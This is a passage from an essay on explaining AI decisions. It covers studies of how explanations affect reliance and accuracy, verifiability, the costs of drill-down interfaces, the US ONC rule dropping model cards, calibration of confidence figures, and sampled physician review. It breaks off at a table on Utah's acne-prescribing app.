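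Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The researchers had expected more persuasive text to increase reliance further, but the extremely persuasive version had no significant effect. Its exaggerated language may have put people off.

When Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately, they found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong ones. They had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated, but it is consistent with the unchanged accuracy. If people had followed both right and wrong predictions 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy should have risen by about 4 points (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10).

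Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from several explanation methods, with and without text written by a recent language model. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points, both on five-point scales. Ratings rose most among people who had seen the fewest such charts before. Truss and colleagues did not measure decisions, and the loan experiment shows why higher ratings can't substitute for measuring them.

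A language model may do less harm by helping people organise evidence than by defending an answer. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* by Quan and Chin (2026), participants chose between two options after uncovering facts about each, one at a time. They could make notes and ask an assistant to summarise them, briefly or in detail. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants chose more accurately with the assistant than without it. Detailed summaries led them to look at more facts, while people with short summaries seemed less likely to search for too long. The samples were small, and the assistant gave no recommendation, so participants had no AI answer to rely on too heavily.

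### Finding the faulty step

Interactive displays have done better than simpler ones when people had to check reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the faulty step.

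About a quarter of the students read the solution as plain text. The others could step through it with buttons in one of three formats: highlighted text, lines resembling computer code, or a graph that linked each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
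| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy, and no two formats differed significantly in time. The students' verdicts on whether each solution was correct are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. Locating the faulty step is a better test because it is much harder to guess. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment also provides little evidence about whether the interactive formats made people reject correct work. Rejecting correct work is f in the checking condition, and it matters more when most outputs are right.

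The statistics also need some caution, because Zhou and colleagues report an identical test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a mistake in at least two of the three cases. The interactive formats also added a summary of the problem and colours that tracked each quantity, so the buttons may not have caused the improvement, and a static page with the same colours and summary might have worked as well. Students could use the buttons to move between steps but could not ask questions.

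### Whether people can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer, which would explain why explanations help with some tasks and not others. An accurate account of how the model reached the answer is not enough. For example, anyone can check a path drawn on a maze by looking at whether it crosses a wall. But a reader who sees which features raised a defendant's risk score still can't tell whether that defendant will reoffend.

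They compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, which is a proposed solution that is easy to check. Suppose someone has to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring that works can take a very long time, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. The check may settle the question in only one direction, because another colouring might still succeed if the proposed one fails.

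A simple calculation shows how much easy checking can be worth. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and a person working alone is right with probability h, including on the cases that the AI gets wrong. If she can recognise every wrong answer, she accepts the right ones and works out the rest herself. Her accuracy is then:

a + (1 − a)·h

If a user and an AI are each right 80% of the time, and she replaces only the AI's wrong answers with her own, together they reach 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96%. Even an AI that is right only 60% of the time would raise her accuracy to 92%. But if both are right 80% of the time and she can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, replacing 30% of each with her own gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 80%, no better than either alone.

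Complementary performance means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier research by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, including the mazes, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 showed it, and in those three people also achieved it with just the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

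The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results had been reported, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, two of the studies used multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld judged that the written explanation in one study did not let people verify the answer, but that the interactive explanation in the other did. Being able to ask questions may have made the difference, but knowing which explanation had worked could also have influenced their judgment.

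The later experiments test the argument more fairly, and most are consistent with it. Users could not verify from the screen whether a loan applicant was creditworthy or a student would pass, and explanations of those predictions increased reliance without significantly improving accuracy. Readers can check steps of arithmetic, however, and students found more faulty steps when the layout made checking easier. The plain text contained the same steps, so the improvement probably came from easier checking rather than extra information. The argument also explains why someone can learn how an admissions algorithm works without getting better at judging its individual decisions.

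The bike-rental study fits Fok and Weld's argument less well. Nobody can verify a forecast of rentals by looking at a curve, yet people beat the model. Feedback during practice may fully explain this, or people may sometimes be able to recognise a mistake without knowing the right answer. For example, a curve that shows rentals rising in high winds would look suspicious to anyone who has cycled in them. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can occasionally reveal a conflict obvious enough to justify ignoring the AI. They also limit their argument to decisions about individual cases and accept that explanations may help developers find faults in a model, as happened with the asthma rule.

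### Checking part of a forecast

People can often verify part of a forecast even when they can't verify the forecast itself. For example, a loan officer can compare the income the model used with a payslip, though she doesn't know whether the applicant will repay.

In an invented example, a model refuses 100 applicants, 10 of them mistakenly, and uses the wrong income for 8 of the 100. Five of those 8 refusals are mistakes (63%), compared with 5 of the other 92 (about 5%). A plain list of inputs is enough for the officer to find the wrong incomes and know which refusals to reconsider. She needs a what-if tool only to find out whether correcting the income would change the result.

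The experiments on loans and defendants gave people little opportunity to spot wrong or missing facts. Participants saw the same facts as the model, eleven about each applicant or seven about each defendant. They had no payslip to check these against and no reason to suspect that a particular fact was wrong or missing. Doctors, recruiters and judges often do have such a reason, so the results are weaker evidence about them than about lay participants. A more relevant experiment would give each participant one important fact that the model lacks, then compare a list of inputs with a what-if tool and a chat assistant. If the list worked just as well, there would be much less reason to build the other two.

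## What it costs to build and run

A list of inputs is cheap to produce because the developer writes it once for each version of the model. A what-if tool or chat assistant has to answer new questions about individual cases, sometimes months after the decision, and the organisation pays for that ability even if nobody uses it.

### Seven kinds of cost

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) sort the costs of explaining AI into seven categories in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*. They argue that an explanation is worth providing only when its total benefit to society exceeds its total cost. They also cite UK research in which cost and resources were the main reason for not providing explanations. Their categories cover every kind of explanation, but a drill-down interface has different costs from a published description of the model.

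| Cost | Drill-down interface | Published description |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Methods, screens and tests for each model | One document for each version |
| Lost accuracy | Only if the developer switches to a weaker, more readable model | None |
| Decision logs | Needed for questions asked later | None |
| Trade secrets | Users may reconstruct the model from its answers | Depends on what the developer publishes |
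| Security and privacy | Users can look for ways round the system, and logs hold personal data | May reveal what the system looks for |
| Lost flexibility | A reason given in one case creates expectations in the next | A stated purpose limits later uses |
| Slower innovation | Developers must retest the explanations after each update | Developers must revise the document |

Design costs are high because no single method suits every system. The triage nurse's screen needs an estimate, a what-if box, a search for the smallest change that would alter the rating, and a list of inputs. Each requires separate code and can fail in different ways. Legal requirements also vary between countries, and Beaudouin and colleagues note that France sets an unusually high standard for government algorithms.

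An interface can reveal a trade secret even if the developer never releases the code. Suppose a score is the sum of 20 weighted inputs and a constant. Anyone who can edit the inputs freely and see exact scores can work out all 21 unknown numbers from 21 well-chosen queries. More complicated models take many more queries. Such a leak matters little when the users are a hospital's own nurses, but a public website would need to limit the number of queries or round the scores.

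A what-if box also creates a security problem. A fraudster could use it to try smaller and smaller payments until the system let one through. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that even a general description of the system can help criminals avoid detection, but a what-if box would let them test a particular plan before carrying it out.

It is less clear that the loss of flexibility harms society. A lender who tells an applicant that her income was £1,000 too low will find it awkward to refuse a similar applicant who earns £1,000 more. That restricts the lender, but applicants may benefit from more consistent decisions. Slower innovation overlaps with the design cost, since building and testing explanations is one reason products come out later.

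The seven categories leave out staff training, the harm from misleading answers, and the time users spend reading explanations, which is counted separately under the checking condition.

### Whether explanations reduce accuracy

Beaudouin and colleagues use money laundering as an example of the harm that lost accuracy could do. They cite estimates that criminal transfers make up 1–2% of global GDP and that the authorities seize less than 1% of them. Banks have named explainability as one reason for not adopting better detection systems, so requiring fully explainable models could let more criminal money through.

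Interrogability reduces accuracy only when a developer chooses a more readable model over a more accurate one. A post hoc explanation leaves the model and its outputs unchanged, but it may not faithfully describe how the model reached its result.

A model may be readable without losing accuracy, as the newer pneumonia model showed. It could represent curves and interactions that a simple weighted sum misses, so part of the loss of accuracy attributed to readability may come from choosing too simple a model. Additive models are much less suitable for images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself.

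Writing out intermediate steps often helps language models solve difficult problems, so readable reasoning can come with better performance. But newer models are getting better at solving problems without writing the steps down. If that continues, requiring every important step to appear in the text could start to reduce accuracy.

If a readable model is less accurate than an opaque one, the extra mistakes can easily cost more than the software. Suppose the readable model makes one more mistake per 1,000 cases, and each mistake costs £1,000. Over 50,000 cases a year, that is 50 extra mistakes, costing £50,000. Developers should therefore measure the difference in accuracy on their own task before assuming that it is zero or unavoidable.

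### Computing the answers

Some questions take more computation to answer than others. When the nurse changes the pulse from 76 to 112, the software runs the model once more, which usually takes a fraction of a second for a model with a few dozen inputs. Searching for the smallest change that would alter the rating may take thousands of runs.

Exact Shapley values can take far more computation, because 20 features form 2²⁰ subsets, or just over a million, and each needs its own estimate. If the software fills in the features missing from each subset with values from 100 other patients, it has to run the model about 105 million times. At 10,000 runs a second, explaining one patient's result would take almost three hours. Each additional feature would double the time.

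Software can avoid most of this work by sampling. It puts the features in a random order, starts with a comparison patient's values and replaces them one by one with the real patient's, recording how much the estimate changes each time. It repeats this with new orders and different comparison patients, then averages the changes for each feature. With 20 features, 500 repetitions take 10,500 runs, or about one second. The result is approximate, and halving the typical error takes four times as many repetitions.

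A faster method exists for models made of decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no tests. The software goes through each tree and tracks what proportion of the subsets would reach each endpoint, so it doesn't have to run the model on every subset. The work grows roughly with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of endpoints in a tree and D the greatest depth. For 500 trees with 64 endpoints each and a depth of six, that is about 1.2 million small steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. The values are exact under the method's own rule for filling gaps, which uses the number of training patients who took each branch.

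These methods make feature attribution practical for most models of tabular data. They may still be too slow for systems with tight deadlines, such as the fraud system that had 200 milliseconds to score a payment and explain the score. A hospital can save money by computing an explanation only when a nurse opens it. If she opens one in ten, the hospital avoids 90% of the computing, but she has to wait for each explanation she opens.

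A chat assistant adds a charge and a delay to every question. Suppose it calls a language model three times per question, to interpret the question, select a tool and write the reply. Each call reads 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and writes 300. At illustrative prices of £4 per million tokens read and £20 per million written, the question costs 7.8p. If each call takes three seconds, the nurse waits nine seconds, which costs the hospital another 10.5p if her time is worth £42 an hour. Even if the charge were several times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of the five minutes of her time assumed in the checking condition.

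Costs rise more quickly when the model being explained is itself a language model. To find out which sentences of a patient's record affected a summary, the software could delete each of 100 sentences in turn and regenerate the summary each time. If each run reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300, one explanation would cost £1.80 at the same prices.

### Answering questions months later

A patient or lawyer may ask about a rating long after the nurse has forgotten it. To reproduce the answer the nurse would have received, the hospital needs the inputs as they stood at the time, because staff may since have corrected the patient's record. It also needs the same version of the model, the threshold for each colour and the explanation code. For sampled Shapley values, it must also keep the random seed and the set of patients whose values replace the features left out of each calculation, or the feature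 shares may differ.

Saving only the explanation the nurse saw is simpler. But if she never asked about the pulse, the saved explanation can't show how the pulse affected the rating.

Beaudouin and colleagues call logging straightforward but very costly. That is plausible for a self-driving car, and they cite an estimate that a car's recorder could hold only the last three hours of driving data. Triage records are much smaller. If each takes two kilobytes, 50,000 of them fill 100 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. The larger expenses are protecting sensitive data and keeping old software working. If an outside company supplies the model and withdraws the old version, the hospital may be unable to rerun it.

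Keeping records can also conflict with privacy law, which generally requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it. In 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive requiring telecoms companies to keep traffic data for up to two years, because it interfered too much with privacy. Deleting data also has drawbacks. Beaudouin and colleagues describe automatic passport gates that keep no record of why a traveller's face failed to match, so the traveller can't get an explanation and researchers have trouble testing whether the gates fail more often for people with darker skin.

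Records of decisions can be valuable even when they contain no explanations. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) discusses records from a US Medicare pilot that used AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the total to 84%, so clinicians approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. An investigator can use these figures to decide where to look, although they can't show why the AI held those requests back or whether its designers meant it to leave doubtful cases to clinicians.

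### The build condition

An interface is worth building if the gains from the questions people ask exceed its yearly cost:

N·r·g > K

Here N is the number of cases a year, r is the share that users question, g is the average net gain from questioning a case, and K is the yearly cost. The gain g comes from the checking condition and already accounts for the user's time and for correct outputs she wrongly overturns. When the nurse questioned a rating with an 8% chance of being wrong, the net gain was about 17 minutes, or £12 at £42 an hour.

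Suppose the yearly cost is £40,000, made up as follows (the figures are invented).

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Building the interface: £90,000 spread over five years | £18,000 |
| Testing and upkeep: 29 days of specialist work at £400 a day | £11,600 |
| Training: one hour for each of 200 nurses | £8,400 |
| Computing, language-model charges and storage | £2,000 |
| **Total** | **£40,000** |

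If nurses question 10% of ratings and each questioned rating gains the hospital £12, the interface is worth building above about 33,000 cases a year. A hospital with 50,000 cases would gain £60,000 a year, and one with 10,000 would gain £12,000. Most of the cost is specialists' and nurses' time. Computing is the smallest item, so cheaper language models would hardly change the break-even point. Specialists have to check the explanations again whenever the developer retrains the model, because a new input or threshold can make an old explanation wrong.

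Getting nurses to ask more questions won't necessarily help. If half of the 5,000 questions were about ratings with only a 1% chance of being wrong, each of those questions would lose about four minutes. The average gain per question would fall to about £4.60 and the total to £23,000, well below the cost.

The hospital should also compare the interface with the next best option, not with no explanation. If a printed list of inputs costs almost nothing and provides half the gain, the interface adds only £6 per question, or £30,000 a year in the larger hospital, and is no longer worth £40,000.

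A supplier with many customers can justify an interface that none of them would build alone, because they share the cost. Suppose ten hospitals with 10,000 cases each use the same model and split the cost of building, testing and maintaining the interface, so that each pays £2,960. If each also spends £1,680 on training 40 nurses and £400 on computing, its total is £5,040, less than half of the £12,000 it gains.

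The condition leaves out benefits that don't come from correcting the rating in question. For example, a nurse might discover a fault that affects every patient with a certain diagnosis. If there were a one in 20 chance each year of a discovery worth £200,000, the expected yearly gain would rise by £10,000. That would not be enough for the small hospital acting alone to break even, but it would be enough for some larger ones.

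### A US rule on information about predictive tools

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the US federal agency that certifies electronic health record software, recently decided that one kind of AI disclosure did not justify its cost. Certification is voluntary for developers, but according to the National Law Review, healthcare providers must use certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites 2024 survey figures in which 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system.

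Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users up to 31 pieces of information about that tool. These include the developer, funding source, intended use and patients, known risks, training data, how the tool was validated, and how it performed. Developers have also had to manage the risks of these tools. Many people call this information a model card and compare it to a nutrition label.

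In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these duties. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026, and the duties end on December 28.

#### ONC's reasons and the objections

A California Department of Justice letter (2026) opposing the proposal sets out ONC's four main reasons. ONC thought most clinical users lacked the time or technical background for the information, and it knew of no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at any of it. The benefits ONC had expected had not appeared. Developers complained that technology companies outside the certification programme did not have to meet the same requirement. ONC also expected a lighter burden to encourage innovation. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for federal nondiscrimination rules.

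The American Hospital Association (2026) objected that hospitals saw the requirement as one of the few transparency standards that helped them buy and introduce AI. If so, counting how often clinicians open a model card leaves out its most important readers, the purchasing committees. A committee may read the card once, but its decision affects every patient the tool assesses.

California had evidence that hospitals needed help. In 2022 its attorney general began asking them how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many relied on suppliers' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally had little insight into how the tools worked. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias. The California Department of Justice also argued that without model cards, hospitals would find it harder to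 comply with a federal rule requiring reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age.

These findings are stronger evidence that information was needed than that model cards provided it. California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important. But the respondents belonged to an organisation that promotes responsible AI, and they could rate transparency as important without committing to anything. The coalition has introduced model cards in 36 health systems, which is better evidence of demand but also suggests that some hospitals could get the information without a federal requirement.

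ONC's evidence was weak too. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed removing it, which left little time to study its effect on patients. The complaint about unequal treatment could equally support extending the requirement to other companies. California argued that if clinicians found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them.

#### Who saves and who pays

The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). We can't work out the cost of the model cards from that figure because it covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, revises seven and cuts back other testing and reporting.

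Little can be inferred from the total, as the earlier estimate shows. Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* (2025) put the projected saving at $1.53 billion for the proposed version, which would have removed 34 criteria. ONC later decided to keep 20 of them, yet the estimate rose slightly. Either those 20 accounted for very little of the expected saving, or ONC changed other parts of the calculation.

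ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* page describes the savings as lower compliance costs for software developers. Hospitals may have to spend more if they still want the information. According to Legal 500, ONC responded that customers probably already pay for these functions in the software's price, and that separate charges would show them what each one costs. But ONC assumed that developers would invest the savings in new technology rather than directly reduce their prices.

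Dropping a model card can save a developer money but cost hospitals more in total. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer spends $200,000 a year on the model card for a tool that 200 hospitals use, and each hospital would have to spend $5,000 to learn the same things without it. If 40 hospitals do, they spend as much as the developer saves. If all 200 do, they spend $1 million. If only ten do, total spending falls, but the other 190 hospitals know less about the tool they use.

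#### What the label could answer

The federal requirement did not enable users to question individual outputs. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, explains that developers could provide the required information by "direct display, drill down, or link out". "Drill down" here meant opening a description of the tool. That description was the same for every patient, so it couldn't answer the triage nurse's question about one man's pulse.

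ONC's decision is therefore weak evidence about whether clinicians want explanations of individual outputs, or whether those explanations are worth their cost. Low use of a general description may even mean that it didn't answer clinicians' questions about their patients.

ONC may return to AI oversight in its next set of rules, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Until then, hospitals will often have to use their contracts to get information that the certification programme used to guarantee. A hospital that wants a drill-down interface should ask for more than the old model card, including permission to rerun the model with altered inputs, and access to earlier versions of it when someone disputes a past decision.

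## When a simple display is enough

A hospital doesn't need to rerun a model if its staff can act safely on a colour or a flag. A simple display can be enough when users can check what it points to, when mistakes do little harm, when it shows the whole rule, or when the tool is well tested and has all the facts its user has. Lack of time is also a reason to keep a display short, but it doesn't make the output safer to follow.

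### Five conditions and what breaks them

If a model highlights a spot on a wrist X-ray, a radiologist can zoom in and look for a fracture line. She doesn't need to know why the model chose that spot, because the image is better evidence of a fracture than any explanation of the model's choice. But highlights don't help with fractures the model missed. If the model marks 90 of 100 fractures, she will find the other ten only if she searches as carefully as she would have without it. Highlights are also insufficient when she can't check the result by looking. For example, a model that predicts who will develop cancer within five years might highlight tissue that looks normal.

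Simple displays also suit suggestions whose errors do little harm or are easy to reverse. If an email program puts a message in the wrong folder, its user loses a few seconds. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state is similarly less willing to let companies try out a use of medical AI if errors would be more harmful or harder to undo. However, people can reverse only the errors they notice, and a clerk may never look for a hospital referral that the software filed under advertising. Small errors can also affect the same people repeatedly, as when a scheduling tool always allows too little time for patients who need an interpreter.

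A point score, such as the published Public Safety Assessment that many US courts use before trial, can show its whole rule on one screen. Once users can see each item and its points, no part of the rule is hidden from them. A display is not enough if someone has recorded an item wrongly, or if it shows only the total. Users may also assume the score covers more than it does. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people explanations on paper of a music recommender, including a complete list of the song features it could use. Every participant still assumed at some point that the recommender used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice.

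A simple display can be enough when the software has been validated and the user knows nothing relevant that the model lacks. Suppose a clinic has used its own patients and cameras to test software that looks for diabetic eye disease. A technician who can't read retinal photographs has no basis for doubting one result more than another, so the measured error rate is the best guide available. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, so adding the explanation did not improve accuracy.

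A new camera, different patients or a software update can make the clinic's error rate out of date, and users may not notice. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 179 people the same four loan predictions, two right and two wrong. They told some participants that the AI was 96% accurate and others 63%, and the stated figure significantly affected how people made decisions. A hospital that displays an accuracy figure measured elsewhere could therefore mislead its staff. Validation is also not enough once the user learns a relevant fact that the model lacks, as the triage nurse did.

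When an alarm shows that a patient's oxygen is falling fast, staff should go to the patient instead of reading about the alarm. Urgency raises c in the checking condition. If each minute of delay did as much harm as losing ten minutes of staff time, the five minutes of questioning in the earlier example would do as much harm as losing 50 minutes of staff time, and the break-even chance of error would rise from 2.3% to about 17%. Urgency doesn't make the output more likely to be right, so the tool needs stronger validation beforehand, and someone should be able to question the output afterwards. Managers can also create time pressure by employing too few staff, and a shorter display doesn't fix that.

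### What a confidence figure has to do

Many displays add a confidence figure to help users decide which outputs to question. To be taken at face value, the figure must be calibrated, meaning that outputs shown with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. More generally, for every confidence level p:

P(output is right | confidence shown is p) = p

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rain forecast. If a model predicts rain with 90% confidence for a set of days and it rains on only 70% of them, the model is overconfident.

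Expected calibration error is a common measure of miscalibration. To calculate it, researchers group outputs with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In the table, three invented tools assess the same 200 cases, and each gets 150 right.

| Tool | Confidence shown | Right answers | Calibration error |
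|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for 100 cases, 60% for 100 | 90 and 60 | 0 |
| B | 75% for all 200 cases | 150 | 0 |
| C | 95% for 100 cases, 85% for 100 | 90 and 60 | 15 points |

Suppose a hospital reviews every output with confidence below 70%. With tool A, staff review 100 cases, which include 40 of the 50 errors. With B or C, they review nothing, because C's figures are too high and B gives every case the same figure, which is above 70%. B's figure is calibrated, but a useful figure must also separate right answers from wrong ones.

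A risk estimate can be calibrated across all patients and still be wrong for a particular patient. Suppose the triage model gives 1,000 patients a 4% chance of an urgent condition, and 40 of them have one. Fifty of the 1,000 take beta-blockers, and eight of those 50 have an urgent condition. The true rate is then 16% for patients on the drug and about 3.4% for everyone else. The nurse knows that her patient takes the drug, but the screen still shows 4%, which is below the 10% threshold for an amber tile.

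Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied how well a calibrated figure combines with what users know. In their experiment, 703 people each saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They could change their guess after seeing an AI's confidence that the card was red. The researchers biased the cards that one group saw. When red was more likely than the AI's calibrated figure indicated, this group tended to see too many black cards, and when red was less likely, too many red ones. Among people who started with the worse guess, those in this group ended with the better one less often than those in the other groups, by at least 15 percentage points. Some of that difference may come from the misleading cards themselves. Adjusting the AI's figures to fit better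 with people's own confidence improved their choices by only about two points.

### How confidence figures fail

Language models can state high confidence even when none of the available answers is right. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one test, they added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Accuracy hardly changed, and only GPT-5's confidence stayed fairly close to its accuracy. Little can be concluded from the warnings, because the questions still contained everything needed to answer them.

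The researchers then replaced the right answer with an option saying there was not enough information to answer. Some models kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence. This test is closer to the problem a clinician faces, but it is still artificial, because the question was answerable and only the right option was missing. All five models are also well behind current ones. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), two small models answered questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning. Their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, even with methods designed to improve it.

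Users can learn to correct for an overconfident tool if they get quick feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was most common, using its confidence as a guide. Participants learned the answer immediately after each of 50 rounds. With an overconfident AI, they correctly judged 55% of its answers in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the confidence figures, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

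The triage nurse would find this much harder, because she may never hear what happened to patients after triage. The confidence figures in the experiment were also unusually informative, since someone who used them perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

An accurate figure may not change what people do. Nizri and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, and ran another version about loans. Calibrating the rain model cut its calibration error from about 9 percentage points to less than 1, but people's decisions didn't follow the forecasts more closely. They did so only when the researchers also adjusted for people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, and low ones as higher. For example, if people react to 90% as though it were 80%, the adjusted display shows 90% when the true chance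 is 80%. That would mislead anyone who took the number literally, such as a lawyer reviewing the decision later. Following a forecast more closely also doesn't guarantee a better decision.

Other evidence is mixed. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgment moved towards the AI's, and in most cases this made their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched to its answer. But the same paper cites a study by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical AI that showed its confidence led to more accurate diagnoses than AI that didn't. Nizri and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence figures helped people adjust their trust and local explanations had no noticeable effect. Neither improved the final decisions, but the result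 gives some support for showing people a single number instead of an explanation.

### What people infer from a short display

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied how much detail a program should show when it rates the mood of people's writing. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. Both used the same model, which added up weights for individual words.

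Before using the program, the 74 participants expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate than the one with a gauge. After trying both, 37 preferred each version. Some found the colours distracting. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the gauge wrongly thought that it took account of the whole context. The colours also exposed mistakes that the gauge did not show. One person rejected the coloured version because it marked "isolated", the most negative thought in the text, as unimportant.

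In a second study, 12 students used the program while describing their thoughts. Half saw the colours as they typed, and the others saw them only after finishing and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Some were confused when a text with mostly green words got a negative rating. One eventually worked out that a single strong word, "upset", could outweigh several mildly positive ones.

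Springer and Whittaker used these findings to argue for progressive disclosure. The studies explain why people might like to start with a simple display, but they did not measure whether starting with one improves decisions. Hiding mistakes from someone using a mood gauge does little harm, but a triage nurse may need to see them.

A short explanation also has to be accurate. Kulesza and colleagues varied how accurately their explanations described the music recommender (soundness) and how much of the system they covered (completeness).

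| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Best understanding, and high trust for most people |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly poor understanding |
| High | Low | Poor understanding, but more trust than with low soundness |
| Low | High | Second-best understanding, but the three lowest trust scores |

Kulesza and colleagues studied a recommender that chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. The least sound explanation replaced the trees with a rule based on one feature, and one participant couldn't understand why it kept returning to loudness. The study found that such oversimplified explanations increased mental effort and reduced trust. Yet the participants who received them also gave their explanations the best ratings for benefit relative to effort, perhaps because the explanations covered so much of the system. With four or five people in each group, the study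 can only suggest explanations for these patterns.

The oversimplified explanation in the study misdescribed the system, so the study doesn't show that short explanations are bad. If pulse and blood pressure both contributed to a green rating, for example, "Rated green because of normal pulse" would give the nurse a false idea of what would happen if the pulse were different. "Normal pulse was one of the main reasons" would be accurate and still short.

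### Detail on request and compulsory review

A layered design combines progressive disclosure with compulsory review of certain cases. The nurse would normally see a colour and a few reasons, with a what-if box one click away. A doctor would have to review a case if the model's confidence was low, the inputs were unusual, or a patient with a low rating later became seriously ill.

Eiband, Schneider and Buschek (2018), in *Normative vs Pragmatic*, give a reason to keep the detail close to the main display. They argue that an explanation meant to help people use the system should appear in small pieces during the task, because very few users will open a separate page. A separate help page may be enough if the explanation exists mainly because people have a right to it. They see the two approaches as compatible, so a hospital could put the what-if box beside the rating and keep the full documentation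 elsewhere.

Each kind of trigger catches different errors. Low confidence can identify close calls if confidence scores tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Limits on the inputs can catch a pulse of zero or a patient much younger than anyone in the training data. A serious outcome can reveal an error that looked like an ordinary result at the time, though too late to help that patient.

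Even used together, triggers miss some errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ratings have low confidence and 20 of those are wrong, while 18 of the other 900 are wrong. Reviewing the 100 could catch 20 errors, but the other 18 would pass as confident outputs. The man on beta-blockers could be one of them. His estimated risk is well below the threshold and his pulse of 76 is normal, so neither the confidence trigger nor the input trigger would stop his case. An outcome trigger would act only after he became seriously ill.

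The nurse can still open the what-if box, but she will only do so if she realises she has a reason to. A colleague who didn't know that beta-blockers slow the pulse would see the same green tile and not question it. The hospital could reduce this risk by stating the most important omission on the first screen, such as "does not consider medication". This helps only with gaps someone has already identified, and users would soon stop reading a long list of omissions.

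### Reviewing a sample

Audits and sampled reviews can find errors without relying on users to suspect them. Utah is testing this approach with a Nolla Health app that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor writing the prescription. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the app began issuing prescriptions on October 5, 2026, and can choose from eight topical medicines. Physician review loosens in three stages.

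| Stage | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before it goes to a pharmacy |
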